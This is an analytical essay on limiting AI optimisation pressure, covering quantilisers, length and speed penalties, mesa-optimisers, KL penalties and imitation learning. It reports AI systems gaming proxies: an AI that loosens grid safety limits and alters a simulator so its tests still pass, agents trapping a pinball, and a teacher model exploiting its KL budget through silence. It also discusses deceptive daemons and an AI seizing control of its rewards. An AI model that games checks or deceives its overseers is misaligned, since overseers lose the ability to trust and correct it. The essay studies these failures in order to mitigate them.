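A quantiliser is an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of actions drawn from a trusted distribution, such as the things people normally do. In a November 2021 LessWrong post, *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, itaibn0 claims that a quantiliser is effectively a perfect optimiser that has to write its strategy in fewer than log2(1/q) bits. A quantiliser that chooses from the top millionth would then be equivalent to an optimiser limited to about 20 bits.

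The first half of itaibn0's argument, that the quantiliser does at least as well, assumes that a random strategy is fairly likely to be short, so that any particular n-bit strategy has a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), for some constant c. A quantiliser that samples from the top 2^−(n+c) of the distribution can therefore only pick the best n-bit strategy or others at least as good.

To show that the optimiser does at least as well, itaibn0 uses a pseudo-random number generator to produce a fixed, numbered list of draws from the distribution. The optimiser can then specify a good draw by its number. If the first 2^20 draws behave like random ones, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is in the top 1/2^20. Three more bits extend the list to about 8.4 million draws and raise that chance to 99.97%. The optimiser also needs some bits to describe the generator and the instruction to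 carry out the chosen draw.

Both halves are informal but broadly right on their own assumptions. However, the constant, which itaibn0 calls "reasonably-sized", may be large. In the first half, it is small only if the distribution favours strategies that are short to write. People may almost never adopt a particular strategy that takes 20 bits to write, in which case a distribution learned from people would give it a probability far below one in a million. In the second half, the optimiser's language has to contain a way to sample from the distribution. This takes very little code for random bits, but for human behaviour the code has to include a model of people, which could be enormous unless the builder supplies the model without counting its length.

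An extra constant in bits also becomes a multiplying factor in the fraction, so a gap of 100 bits means that the matching quantiliser has to use a fraction about 10^30 times smaller. Picking from the top 10% corresponds to only 3.3 bits, so adding even a modest constant leaves very little of the equivalence.

itaibn0 concludes from this argument that quantilisers are a failure, because MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and was generally not satisfied with the idea. That doesn't follow, because the equivalence concerns how well the two agents score, while the case for quantilisers is about safety. With q at 1/2^20, a quantiliser makes any action at most about a million times more likely than it is under the trusted distribution. If people would cause a certain disaster once in a trillion tries, the quantiliser causes it at most about once in a million. An optimiser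 that chooses among all 20-bit programs has no such bound, and it picks a disastrous program every time if that program scores best.

But the optimiser can be about as safe as the quantiliser if its 20 bits only choose among a million fresh draws from the trusted distribution. The chance that the disaster is among those draws is then about one in a million. A reader of the post gave a smaller example, in which people steer a coffee-making robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time. A 25% quantiliser trained on their attempts is equivalent to an imitator of those people plus a superintelligence that can send it only two bits. A 25% quantiliser applied to random motor commands would mostly leave the robot twitching on the floor. The two bits are safe in the first case because they select from imitations of human attempts, and a length limit alone doesn't control what the bits select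 from.

### Short plans that point to powerful things

A plan's length doesn't include the length of whatever the plan refers to. Plan D takes only 25 words because it can name an unrestricted AI that already exists. If the plan had to include a design for that AI, it would be very long. The penalty may therefore work well in a world without such systems but fail in one where anybody can use them.

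The equivalence argument relies on this kind of pointing. To justify a small constant, itaibn0 suggests strategies such as walking to a computer, typing in a program and attaching whatever equipment the program needs. A few bits can then start something very complicated, because the computer does the remaining work. Where this is possible, limiting the AI's output does little to limit its effects.

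Programming languages make the problem worse, because "search every plan and carry out the one most likely to succeed" is a short program. Suppose an unrestricted optimiser does an immense search and chooses a plan a million words long. That plan's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the search program plus descriptions of the goal and of the world model used to score plans. If the world model is short enough, the plan may count as simple even though it is one of the most heavily optimised plans possible.

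Charging for the written text doesn't remove this loophole, because the AI can submit the search program instead of the million words. Submitting the program also avoids the computation charge, which only covers computation done before the AI submits its plan. The builder would have to extend that charge to all computation done while carrying out the plan, or reject plans that contain programs. Even then, a plan made only of ordinary actions can include a message asking someone else to run a program.

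A more reliable remedy is to choose a language with nothing dangerous in it. For example, a warehouse robot might accept only 1,024 operations, each with a 10-bit code. A 20-bit plan is a pair of operations, and the builder could simulate all of the roughly one million pairs before switching the robot on. Most of the safety comes from the list of operations, but the length limit lets the builder check every combination. There are 2^100 plans of ten operations, far too many to check. A cure for a disease would presumably need a much longer plan than that, in a much richer language.

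### What the plan leaves out

Short instructions work between people because the listener already knows a great deal. A clerk who reads "order 101 boxes of paperclips" knows to use the company's account, choose a normal supplier and have the boxes delivered to the office. The plan omits these details, so whoever carries it out has to supply them. An optimiser may supply whatever details make success most likely, and the plan's author is not penalised for the length of that extra planning.

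The plan's length therefore depends on its reader. A more capable reader needs fewer words, so the penalty rewards the AI for leaving as much as possible to the most capable system available. A very short plan such as "Cure this patient's cancer" is reasonable advice to a hospital but a dangerous instruction to the powerful AI that Armstrong and Levinstein describe.

A length penalty also applies to every precaution. Plan A is 20 words longer than plan C because it specifies how to pay. Phrases such as "ask the owner first" or "stop if anyone objects" lengthen a plan without necessarily making it more likely to pass the test, so an AI penalised for length will drop them.

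The builder can reduce this problem by making the precautions the reader's default behaviour, so that they add nothing to the plan's length. If the reader pays from the right account and stops when someone objects, unless the plan contains explicit instructions to do otherwise, a safe plan can be short and a fraudulent one needs extra words to override the rules. The dependence on language then helps the builder. But the builder has to think of the rules in advance, which brings back some of the work of specifying what people care about. The rules also bind only a reader that follows them, and Plan D would go to a different reader.

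### Short programs that search

The AI that a builder wants to restrain may be a program produced by training. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser, because it searches possible programs for one that performs well. If the resulting program itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Nobody writes that goal directly. A program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to look for doors or for red things, and the difference appears only when it meets a blue door.

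Hubinger and colleagues argue that pressure for short programs favours mesa-optimisers, using the example of a single long maze. A program can solve the maze by storing every turn or by using a general method that searches for a route through any maze. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route has 1,000 left-or-right turns and so takes 1,000 bits to store, while the general method takes 600. A penalty on length favours the general method, even though the program is trained on only one maze. Penalising running time instead favours the stored route, because reading out a list of turns is quicker than searching for them.

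They generalise this into a hypothesis that penalties on length favour mesa-optimisers and penalties on time disfavour them. A length penalty favours programs that work out what to do when they run, while a time penalty favours programs for which the training process has done that work in advance.

Varied tasks can favour search even without a length penalty. In the paper's simplified model, training has a total of P bits of optimisation power to spend and the program has to cope with N situations, each needing a completely different response. Building a program that can do x bits of optimisation for itself takes f(x) of the total, and training spreads the rest evenly over the situations. The best x is the one that maximises:

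**(P − f(x))/N + x**

Suppose P is 1,000 and it takes 200 bits to build a program that can do 10 bits of search. With 10 situations, the program gets 80 + 10 = 90 bits for each one if it can search and 100 if it can't. With 100 situations, it gets 8 + 10 = 18 bits for each one with search and 10 without. Hubinger's group calls this a toy model with many questionable simplifications, and offers no experiment to support it. They chose to keep the paper theoretical partly because they expected mesa-optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

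Joe Carlsmith, who has written about AI systems that might pretend to be safe during training, complains that discussions of simplicity are often "problematically vague" about what the word means and how training is supposed to select for it. In the maze argument, simplicity clearly means length of code, but it is much less clear that ordinary training selects for short code in any particular language.

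The argument matters for Houshalter's penalty when the plan is itself a program. Houshalter hoped that a length penalty would stop the AI from submitting its own source code, because that code would have to be very short. If powerful search programs can be short, a penalty mild enough to allow a useful plan may also allow such a program.

### Whether the fastest program can be deceptive

If penalising length favours hidden optimisers, a designer might hope to exclude them by rewarding speed. Paul Christiano presented this idea as a conjecture in *Open question* (2018), an informal post about boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. He asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, meaning the one with the fewest gates, can be a "daemon", a goal-seeking program that gives good answers only as long as this serves its own ends.

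He suspects that it can't. A daemon has to work out whether to answer well, and during training it always decides to. A smaller circuit could answer well without that reasoning, and it would then be unable to decide otherwise later. Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, which gives the most weight to short programs and doesn't limit their computing time.

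He had no proof and described two obstacles to finding one. The first was that nobody had a precise definition of a daemon. The second was that a daemon's code might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could turn it into the smaller circuit. That possibility rules out the most natural kind of proof, which would supply such a procedure. A proof would instead have to show that the smaller circuit exists without showing how to find it.

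Hubinger argued the opposite the following year in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. He agreed that short programs are risky, because many powerful optimisers with very simple goals are short, and most simple goals are not what people want. He also agreed that a deceptive program loses time by checking whether training is over. But he thought the fastest program for some problems might be one that learns, and that what it learned might be deceptive.

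Hubinger's proof starts from a set of tasks for which the smallest adequate circuit first learns a policy and then runs it. He assumes that the learned policy is deceptive on at least one of these tasks. He then combines the tasks into one large task, which starts at random in one of the originals and stays there. A circuit does well enough on the large task exactly when it does well enough on the originals on average, so the smallest adequate circuit is the same for both. That circuit is therefore deceptive on part of the large task.

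He proved that if such a set of tasks exists, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. Nobody has shown that such a set exists. One commenter observed that the proof uses no particular property of deception and doesn't need the circuit to do any searching. It shows only that a bad result somewhere in a set of tasks carries over to one combined task. The converse is trivial, since a single task is already a set, so the substantive question is whether such a set exists.

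Another commenter challenged that assumption, asking why the fastest program would learn a policy rather than have one built in. The commenter argued that people use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a direct program, but that such a program, if it exists, would presumably be faster. Hubinger replied that a table of ready-made answers grows with the number of problems, while a learning method stays the same size. For example, he would be surprised if a step-by-step method such as gradient descent weren't the fastest way to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter accepted that a table fails when there are infinitely many possible inputs, but still expected a collection of good direct rules to beat learning.

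The objection is strong for narrow tasks, where a designer can imagine the whole answer being built in. It is weaker for a system that has to handle problems nobody foresaw, which is the kind a builder would most want to restrain. Hubinger concluded that a penalty on computation time might still be part of a solution but can't be all of it, because it doesn't make the circuit search for other minimal circuits. He left open whether some other penalty could extend the protection to whatever the program itself learns.

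Later writers still disagree. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews the claim that strong pressure for speed might remove the extra thinking that deception requires. Drawing on Hubinger's argument, it replies that with enough variety in the tasks, pressure for speed and pressure for simplicity both select programs that learn. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, from the same year, leaves open the possibility that some form of speed pressure prevents deception. It also discusses the related problem of getting an AI to report what it knows instead of what a person would believe. Penalties of this sort can help the honest program, but the writer had found none that worked without an added length penalty, and none that fully solved the problem if the honest program could be arbitrarily more complex than its rival.

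A builder may not be able to choose speed alone. Christiano thought his question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods already have a strong preference for simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues add that a program that can store intermediate results and return to them later avoids some of the pressure for speed, because it has more time to finish a search.

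## Keeping the choice close to what an ordinary agent would do

Penalties on computation and plan length restrain an AI's search only indirectly, and a dangerous plan can be both quick to find and short to write. A builder can limit optimisation pressure more directly by making the AI choose roughly as a trusted agent would. For example, few office clerks would choose plan D, which hands the paperclip job to an unrestricted AI.

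### How a quantiliser chooses

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser as a safer alternative to agents that maximise. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of her proposal, describes it as a compromise between a person and a maximiser. The builder supplies a trusted distribution D, which gives the probability that an ordinary agent would take each action. The quantiliser then works in four steps:

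1. It ranks the actions by their expected score on the proxy objective.
2. Starting with the best, it collects actions until their probabilities under D add up to q.
3. It discards all the others.
4. It picks one of the collected actions at random, keeping their relative frequencies under D.

Suppose D describes what 10,000 office clerks do when asked for 10,080 paperclips. The numbers are illustrative. Plan E is new, and consists of buying whatever the nearest shops have in stock.

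| Plan | Chance of success | Clerks who choose it | Quantiliser, q = 10% | Quantiliser, q = 1% | Quantiliser, q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: triple order, guards, counting machines | 0.9999 | 9 | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| D: tell an unrestricted AI to get the clips | 0.97 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| A: order 101 boxes | 0.93 | 7,000 | 99% | 90% | 0 |
| C: charge a stranger's account | 0.91 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
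| E: buy from the nearest shops | 0.80 | 2,890 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With q at 10%, the quantiliser keeps the 1,000 clerks whose plans score best and copies one of them at random, so it nearly always places the ordinary order. With q at 0.1%, it keeps only ten clerks, nine of whom hire guards. At 100% it imitates the clerks, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to plans that clerks have used.

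### Why no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely

The probabilities of the collected actions add up to q, so the quantiliser divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1. If an action straddles the cut-off, as plan A does at 10%, only part of its probability counts and it ends up with less. Discarded actions get zero. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action a, then for every action:

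**Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q**

With q at 0.01, a disaster that an ordinary agent would cause once in a million tries becomes at most 100 times as likely, or once in 10,000 tries. The builder needs to know only that ordinary agents rarely cause the disaster, not what the disaster is.

Average costs obey the same limit. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the proxy objective leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

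**E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q**

On average, a 10% quantiliser therefore does at most 10 times as much hidden harm as sampling from the trusted distribution would, and a 1% quantiliser does at most 100 times as much. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilising is the best strategy that keeps harm this low.

The bound gives little protection against misbehaviour that is already common. One clerk in a hundred commits the fraud in plan C, and the quantiliser avoids it only because the honest order scores slightly better. If the fraud had a 94% chance of success, it would rank above the honest order, and a 1% quantiliser would commit it 90% of the time.

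Delegation is similar. Unlike a satisficer, a quantiliser will rarely build a maximiser if delegation is very unusual in its trusted distribution. In the table, a 1% quantiliser chooses plan D once in 100 tries. But if 500 of the clerks routinely gave such jobs to an unrestricted AI, the quantiliser would choose plan D 91% of the time.

### What the guarantee assumes about costs

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* states Taylor's assumption that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the trusted distribution stays below a fixed limit. The proxy may therefore overrate an action by any amount, but it never underrates one, and it doesn't overrate ordinary behaviour by much on average.

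Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when this assumption fails. Carey splits the designer's true goal into an explicit reward U, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward I, which it doesn't. Human demonstrations are adequate to degree k if the average implicit reward of the demonstrated actions is at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will still do it properly when showing how the task is done. If no action has an implicit reward above c, the quantiliser's true performance is at least:

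**E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q**

If a task is worth 1, k is 0.02, and there are no hidden benefits (so c is zero), the hidden loss is at most 0.04 for a 50% quantiliser and 0.2 for a 10% one. For a 1% quantiliser it could reach 2, twice what the task is worth.

Hidden benefits make the guarantee much weaker. People may occasionally do harm at work and make up for it by doing things nobody asked for, such as reporting a gas leak. Their average implicit reward is then close to zero. But reporting a gas leak doesn't produce paperclips, so a quantiliser may discard it and keep the harm. With q at 0.1, hidden benefits of only 0.1 per action can lower the guarantee by 0.9.

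If hidden benefits have no upper limit, a quantiliser with q below 1 has no guarantee, and only pure imitation does. If hidden losses are limited while benefits are not, Carey shows that either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. The quantiliser is the best choice only when hidden benefits are limited and hidden losses aren't. This makes it suitable for a narrow task with a known best result and many ways to go wrong, but not for a general-purpose agent, whose ordinary actions may have enormous unplanned effects in both directions.

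Carey also explains why a builder can't just add a bonus for ordinary behaviour to the score and maximise the total. An agent built this way settles on a single action and takes it every time. Even if people take that action only once in a million tries, the agent takes it with probability 1, so a hidden loss that people hardly ever cause may become certain. The quantiliser avoids this by choosing at random.

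Repeated choices are a further weakness, which MIRI's summary also mentions. An agent that quantilises ten times in a row with q at 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Quantilising once over complete ten-step plans reduces the factor to 10, but the agent then has to rank every possible plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this for tasks in which each result depends only on the current state and action. It treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty at every step and makes an independence assumption about costs. Its algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so under these conditions quantilising is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

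### Tests with human players

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated games in 2019, using small neural networks that learned from recordings of people playing. In each game, an optimiser with a misleading proxy found a loophole:

- In Mountain Car, the player has to drive a car out of a valley to a finishing line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The optimiser parked on the right-hand hill.
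- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The optimiser leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the score, while the designer also wanted players not to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. The optimiser trapped it.

Carey made a quantiliser by ranking the recorded games on their proxy score and training a network to imitate only the top fraction. There were 901 recordings for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

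The quantilisers did better than the optimiser in all three games, including the two where the theory gave no guarantee. But pure imitation also avoids most loopholes, and the quantilisers seldom improved on it. In Hopper, the 1% quantiliser did substantially better than imitation, while quantilisers with a larger q did about the same. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only game that met the theory's assumption, so the results didn't follow the theory closely.

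One likely reason is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 recordings is only about four games. Carey notes that these agents only approximated a true quantiliser, because they had samples of human play and not the distribution itself. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but although it outperformed optimisation, it outperformed imitation in only one of the three games.

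### Charging for departures with a KL penalty

A KL penalty makes the AI pay for departing from the trusted distribution but sets no separate limit for each action. The KL divergence of the AI's distribution P from the trusted distribution D is:

**KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/D(a))**

It measures how much evidence an observer would get, per choice and on average, that P and not D was producing the actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The AI then chooses P to maximise:

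**λ·E_P[proxy score] − KL(P‖D)**

Here λ sets the optimisation pressure. At zero the AI copies the trusted distribution, and a larger λ gives the penalty less weight. The best P multiplies each action's probability under the trusted distribution by e^(λ × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 2 and one action scores one point more than another, the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's increases by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

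A quantiliser never multiplies a probability by more than 1/q, so its divergence is at most log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats when q is 0.01. But limiting an agent's divergence to 4.6 nats doesn't impose the same cap on each probability. Because divergence is an average, the agent could use the whole allowance on one action and raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 38%. The 1% quantiliser could raise it to at most one in 10,000. An agent would need 13.8 nats to cause the disaster every time.

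A limit on KL divergence does rule out some actions completely, because if the trusted distribution D gives an action zero probability, taking it even occasionally makes the divergence infinite. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare this with a limit on total variation distance, which measures only how much probability the agent has moved. They prove that the best policy under that limit makes only the actions with the highest proxy score more likely, however strange those actions are, even if D is perfect.

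Companies that train language models commonly use KL penalties to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. How well this stops the model from seeking loopholes during training is a separate question that experiments have to answer.

### How much a safe objective has to specify

The alternative to limiting the AI is to write a better objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information that would take. They study objectives that score only the outcome, not how the agent brought it about. The designer's true reward r* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, while the agent has a proxy r̂. A highly capable agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

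Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. The first acts without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes, like a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will fall over and lie there. The highest expected true reward such an agent can achieve is V₀. The second knows the environment perfectly but optimises a goal that carries no information about what the designer wants. Its expected true reward is V̄, with a standard deviation of σ̄. They expect V̄ to be far lower than V₀, because a superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

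Their Theorem 1 says that if the capable agent avoids catastrophe in this sense, its proxy must satisfy:

**I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))**

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. Bern(x) is a coin that comes up heads with probability x. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent would achieve it if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest of these probabilities.

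The KL term grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. The factor 1/p appears because that outcome may be impossible. The designer doesn't know in advance what the agent will be able to achieve, so the proxy needs something like a list of alternatives, and the agent would have to go through about 1/p entries before reaching one it could achieve. In the simplest example, every outcome has a random label from 1 to L, and only the outcomes with one unknown label are possible. A safe proxy has to identify a good outcome for nearly every label, so it needs about L times as much information.

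Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. The KL term is then about 4 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to write by hand but less than many training datasets contain, though only information about the designer's wishes counts. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. Their example is an AI that maintains software, where an outcome is a complete record of the AI's future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. For the KL term alone to reach a terabyte in this example, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Nobody has measured it, but it may be that small, since almost every possible record of that length is gibberish.

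The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real preferences aren't like this, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a slightly longer one. Theorem 2 therefore groups outcomes so that rewards are equal within each group and independent between groups. The same formula applies, but p is now the chance of achieving the most attainable group.

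Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays tiny because, in a predictable environment, similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This is the most doubtful step. An agent running an electricity grid can't produce one exact record of sensor readings in every environment, but it can probably keep the lights on in most of them. If "the lights stay on" is one of the groups, p is close to 1 and the minimum falls to a few bits, which is too low to show that a safe objective is hard to specify.

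Their grid example still illustrates well why capability matters. A utility company rewards an AI for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent taking random actions would probably not even get a change accepted into the software.

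### Goldilocks' Law

Theorem 3 of the same paper is the argument for restraint. Let P₀ choose evenly among the best uninformed policies, and let the agent maximise λ times its expected proxy reward minus its KL divergence from P₀. If V_λ is its expected true reward, the theorem states:

**For every K > 0, there are a proxy r̂ and a pressure λ > 0 with I(r*; r̂) ≤ K and V_λ > V₀.**

No matter how few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some amount of optimisation pressure does better than acting without information. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't require independent rewards, but it assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes. It also needs the mild condition that the best uninformed policies have some chance of differing in how well they really do.

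The proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise:

**r̂ = ηr* + noise**

Making η small enough leaves as little information in the proxy as we like. When λ is zero, the agent follows P₀ and earns V₀. As λ rises from zero, the noise shifts probability towards good and bad policies equally on average, while the ηr* term shifts it towards good ones. The expected true reward therefore initially rises at η times the average variance in true reward among the policies in P₀. The condition makes this variance positive, so any small enough positive λ improves on V₀.

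The improvement may be tiny. If two uninformed policies have true values of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01, and with η and λ both at 0.1, the agent gains about 0.0001. The abstract calls the results of correctly limited capabilities "valuable outcomes", which is more than the theorem guarantees.

The theorem also shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The errors in that proxy are purely random, whereas a loophole is a systematic error that rewards one kind of behaviour every time. A builder who already has a proxy can't conclude that there is a safe amount of optimisation pressure for it, and the proof doesn't show how to find the right λ without knowing the true reward.

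Marklund and colleagues suggest that early stopping, which ends training before the agent has learned everything it could, limits capabilities much as staying close to a base policy does. Both methods reduce how much the agent learns about its environment and how useful it can be. Marklund and colleagues would also like the designer to keep correcting the proxy as the agent acts, but their theorems don't cover that case.

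They describe "simple or random" behaviour as safe under their conditions. In their model, behaviour is safe if the agent chooses it without information about the environment, because bringing about an extreme outcome requires such information. The length of the program that produces the behaviour doesn't matter, since even a short search program can use everything the agent knows.

### When the trusted agent is only an imitation

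Nobody can write down the exact probabilities with which people act, so the builder trains a model to predict people and keeps the AI close to that model. Cohen and colleagues show that using a predictive model in place of the true probabilities can remove the protection.

An AI can stay close to an imitator of human behaviour without staying close to human behaviour itself, even if the imitator is accurate. Suppose people never press a certain button, and an imitator trained on their behaviour presses it once in 1,000 tries. The imitator is a good approximation by the usual measure, and an AI that copies it exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it. But the AI's KL divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes presses a button they never press.

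The main result concerns an ideal imitator that predicts people by Solomonoff induction, and so gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. Let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x, let U be the AI's goal and let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E occurs, some policy gets more than any chosen value v below the maximum, and its divergence from the imitator for the rest of the AI's life is, up to a factor that depends on the units, less than:

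**d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)**

The constant d covers a search routine and a few other instructions. The last term is the length of a program that outputs the product of v and the probability that the imitator, ξ, gives to the AI's history so far.

For every explanation of human behaviour, the proof constructs a second one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that people will do whatever the search routine recommends. The second program is longer only because it also specifies the goal, the search and how to recognise E. If this takes 300 extra bits, the second explanation starts with at least 2^−300 times the weight of the original, and no amount of data from before E can distinguish them. The imitator therefore gives near-optimal behaviour a probability of at least 2^−300, so the AI can adopt that behaviour permanently while diverging from the imitator by no more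 than about 300 bits in total, or 0.0003 bits per action over a million actions.

More training data hardly helps, because it affects the formula only as simple events gradually stop being unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

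Whether this is dangerous depends on the goal. The paper considers an AI whose goal is to maximise its total reward, which is very short to write down, and supposes that it could guarantee the maximum only by taking control of the rewards away from people. If the AI is clever enough to see this, it can wait for something new and simple to happen and then take control, even though no human it imitates would do so.

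The result doesn't show that every KL limit fails. An agent needs a total KL budget of roughly 300 bits to make this switch with certainty. A 1% quantiliser over whole-life plans has the equivalent of 6.6 bits, so it is at most 100 times as likely as the imitator to make the switch. Doing useful work within such a small budget is hard, especially since the budget has to cover the agent's whole lifetime. A builder who sets a small limit for each action may be allowing a very large total.

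### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was then close to the state of the art. The AI played a teacher in a conversation. The unmodified Mixtral played the student and was also the policy that the AI had to stay close to. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the AI received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

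The researchers found that with the usual penalty, the AI either learned nothing or ignored the penalty once it found a strategy with a high enough reward. They therefore gave it a strict KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little.

The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the reply is empty, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many empty replies fit in one conversation. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. They used most of their nats in the first few turns. After that, the model assigned a high probability to silence, so staying silent used almost no more. The agents with 10 nats used nearly all of them trying to keep the conversation silent, but couldn't do so reliably.

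GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had optimised less:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model against 20 nats | Unmodified, 88.7% | Unmodified, 96.0% |
| Unmodified model against 10 nats | Unmodified, 84.7% | Unmodified, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

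A budget of 10 nats lets an agent settle permanently on behaviour that the model produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. They conclude that the agent was probably further from real people than from the model that imitates them. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, the teacher was silent about as often with 10 nats and more often with 20, although the divergence per token was lower.

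The experiment supports part of the theory. An imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour that people don't show, and an optimiser can find that behaviour without departing far from the imitator. But the behaviour it found here, silence, is simple in itself. The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, and it depends on the fact that a search for the best plan can be a short program. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test that step and that both the model and its training were too weak to show the full failure.

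### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is an imitator that keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. Where the explanations disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person what to do.

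If the correct explanation is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than people do. An AI within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of people. Anything they would never do has zero probability, so the AI can't do it under any finite budget. By lowering the cut-off for staying in the set, the builder can make the probability that the correct explanation stays as high as they want, provided it was among the explanations the imitator started with.

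This approach requires people to be available, because in a new situation the explanations may disagree about everything, and the AI can then only ask for help. Cohen and others had earlier proved that, for the imitator alone, the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite number over infinite time. The imitator therefore can't keep asking 10% of the time for ever, but the result doesn't establish when the requests become rare enough to be practical.

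No one knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so the paper has no experiment on it. An obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might make the same mistake. They also expect the method to limit how far an AI can surpass people and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

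### Seeking power without maximising

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that the tendency to seek power doesn't come from maximising, so an agent that doesn't maximise may still have it. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die immediately, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Staying alive counts as seeking power here because it leaves more options open.

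Suppose an agent values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, and so chooses death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Each goal that favours death has two rearrangements that favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing its settings in this way redirects its choices. They prove that if every setting that favours outcome set A has n distinct rearrangements that favour set B, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

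A decision rule can tend towards survival without maximising. Suppose a satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5, and one of three outcomes is worth 10 while the others are worth zero. It picks death only when death is the outcome worth 10, so it picks survival under two of the three possible arrangements. A quantiliser whose trusted distribution gives every plan the same probability has the same tendency. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning methods will also be more retargetable, since people want systems they can direct to many different tasks.

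Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* questions how much results of this kind support the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival. There is certainly a large gap between the Pac-Man example and that claim. The theorem gives equal weight to every rearrangement of a goal, but designers don't choose goals by rearranging them at random. Keeping two fruits within reach is also very different from taking power away from people, and a theorem about the number of options doesn't show how often the first would lead to the second.

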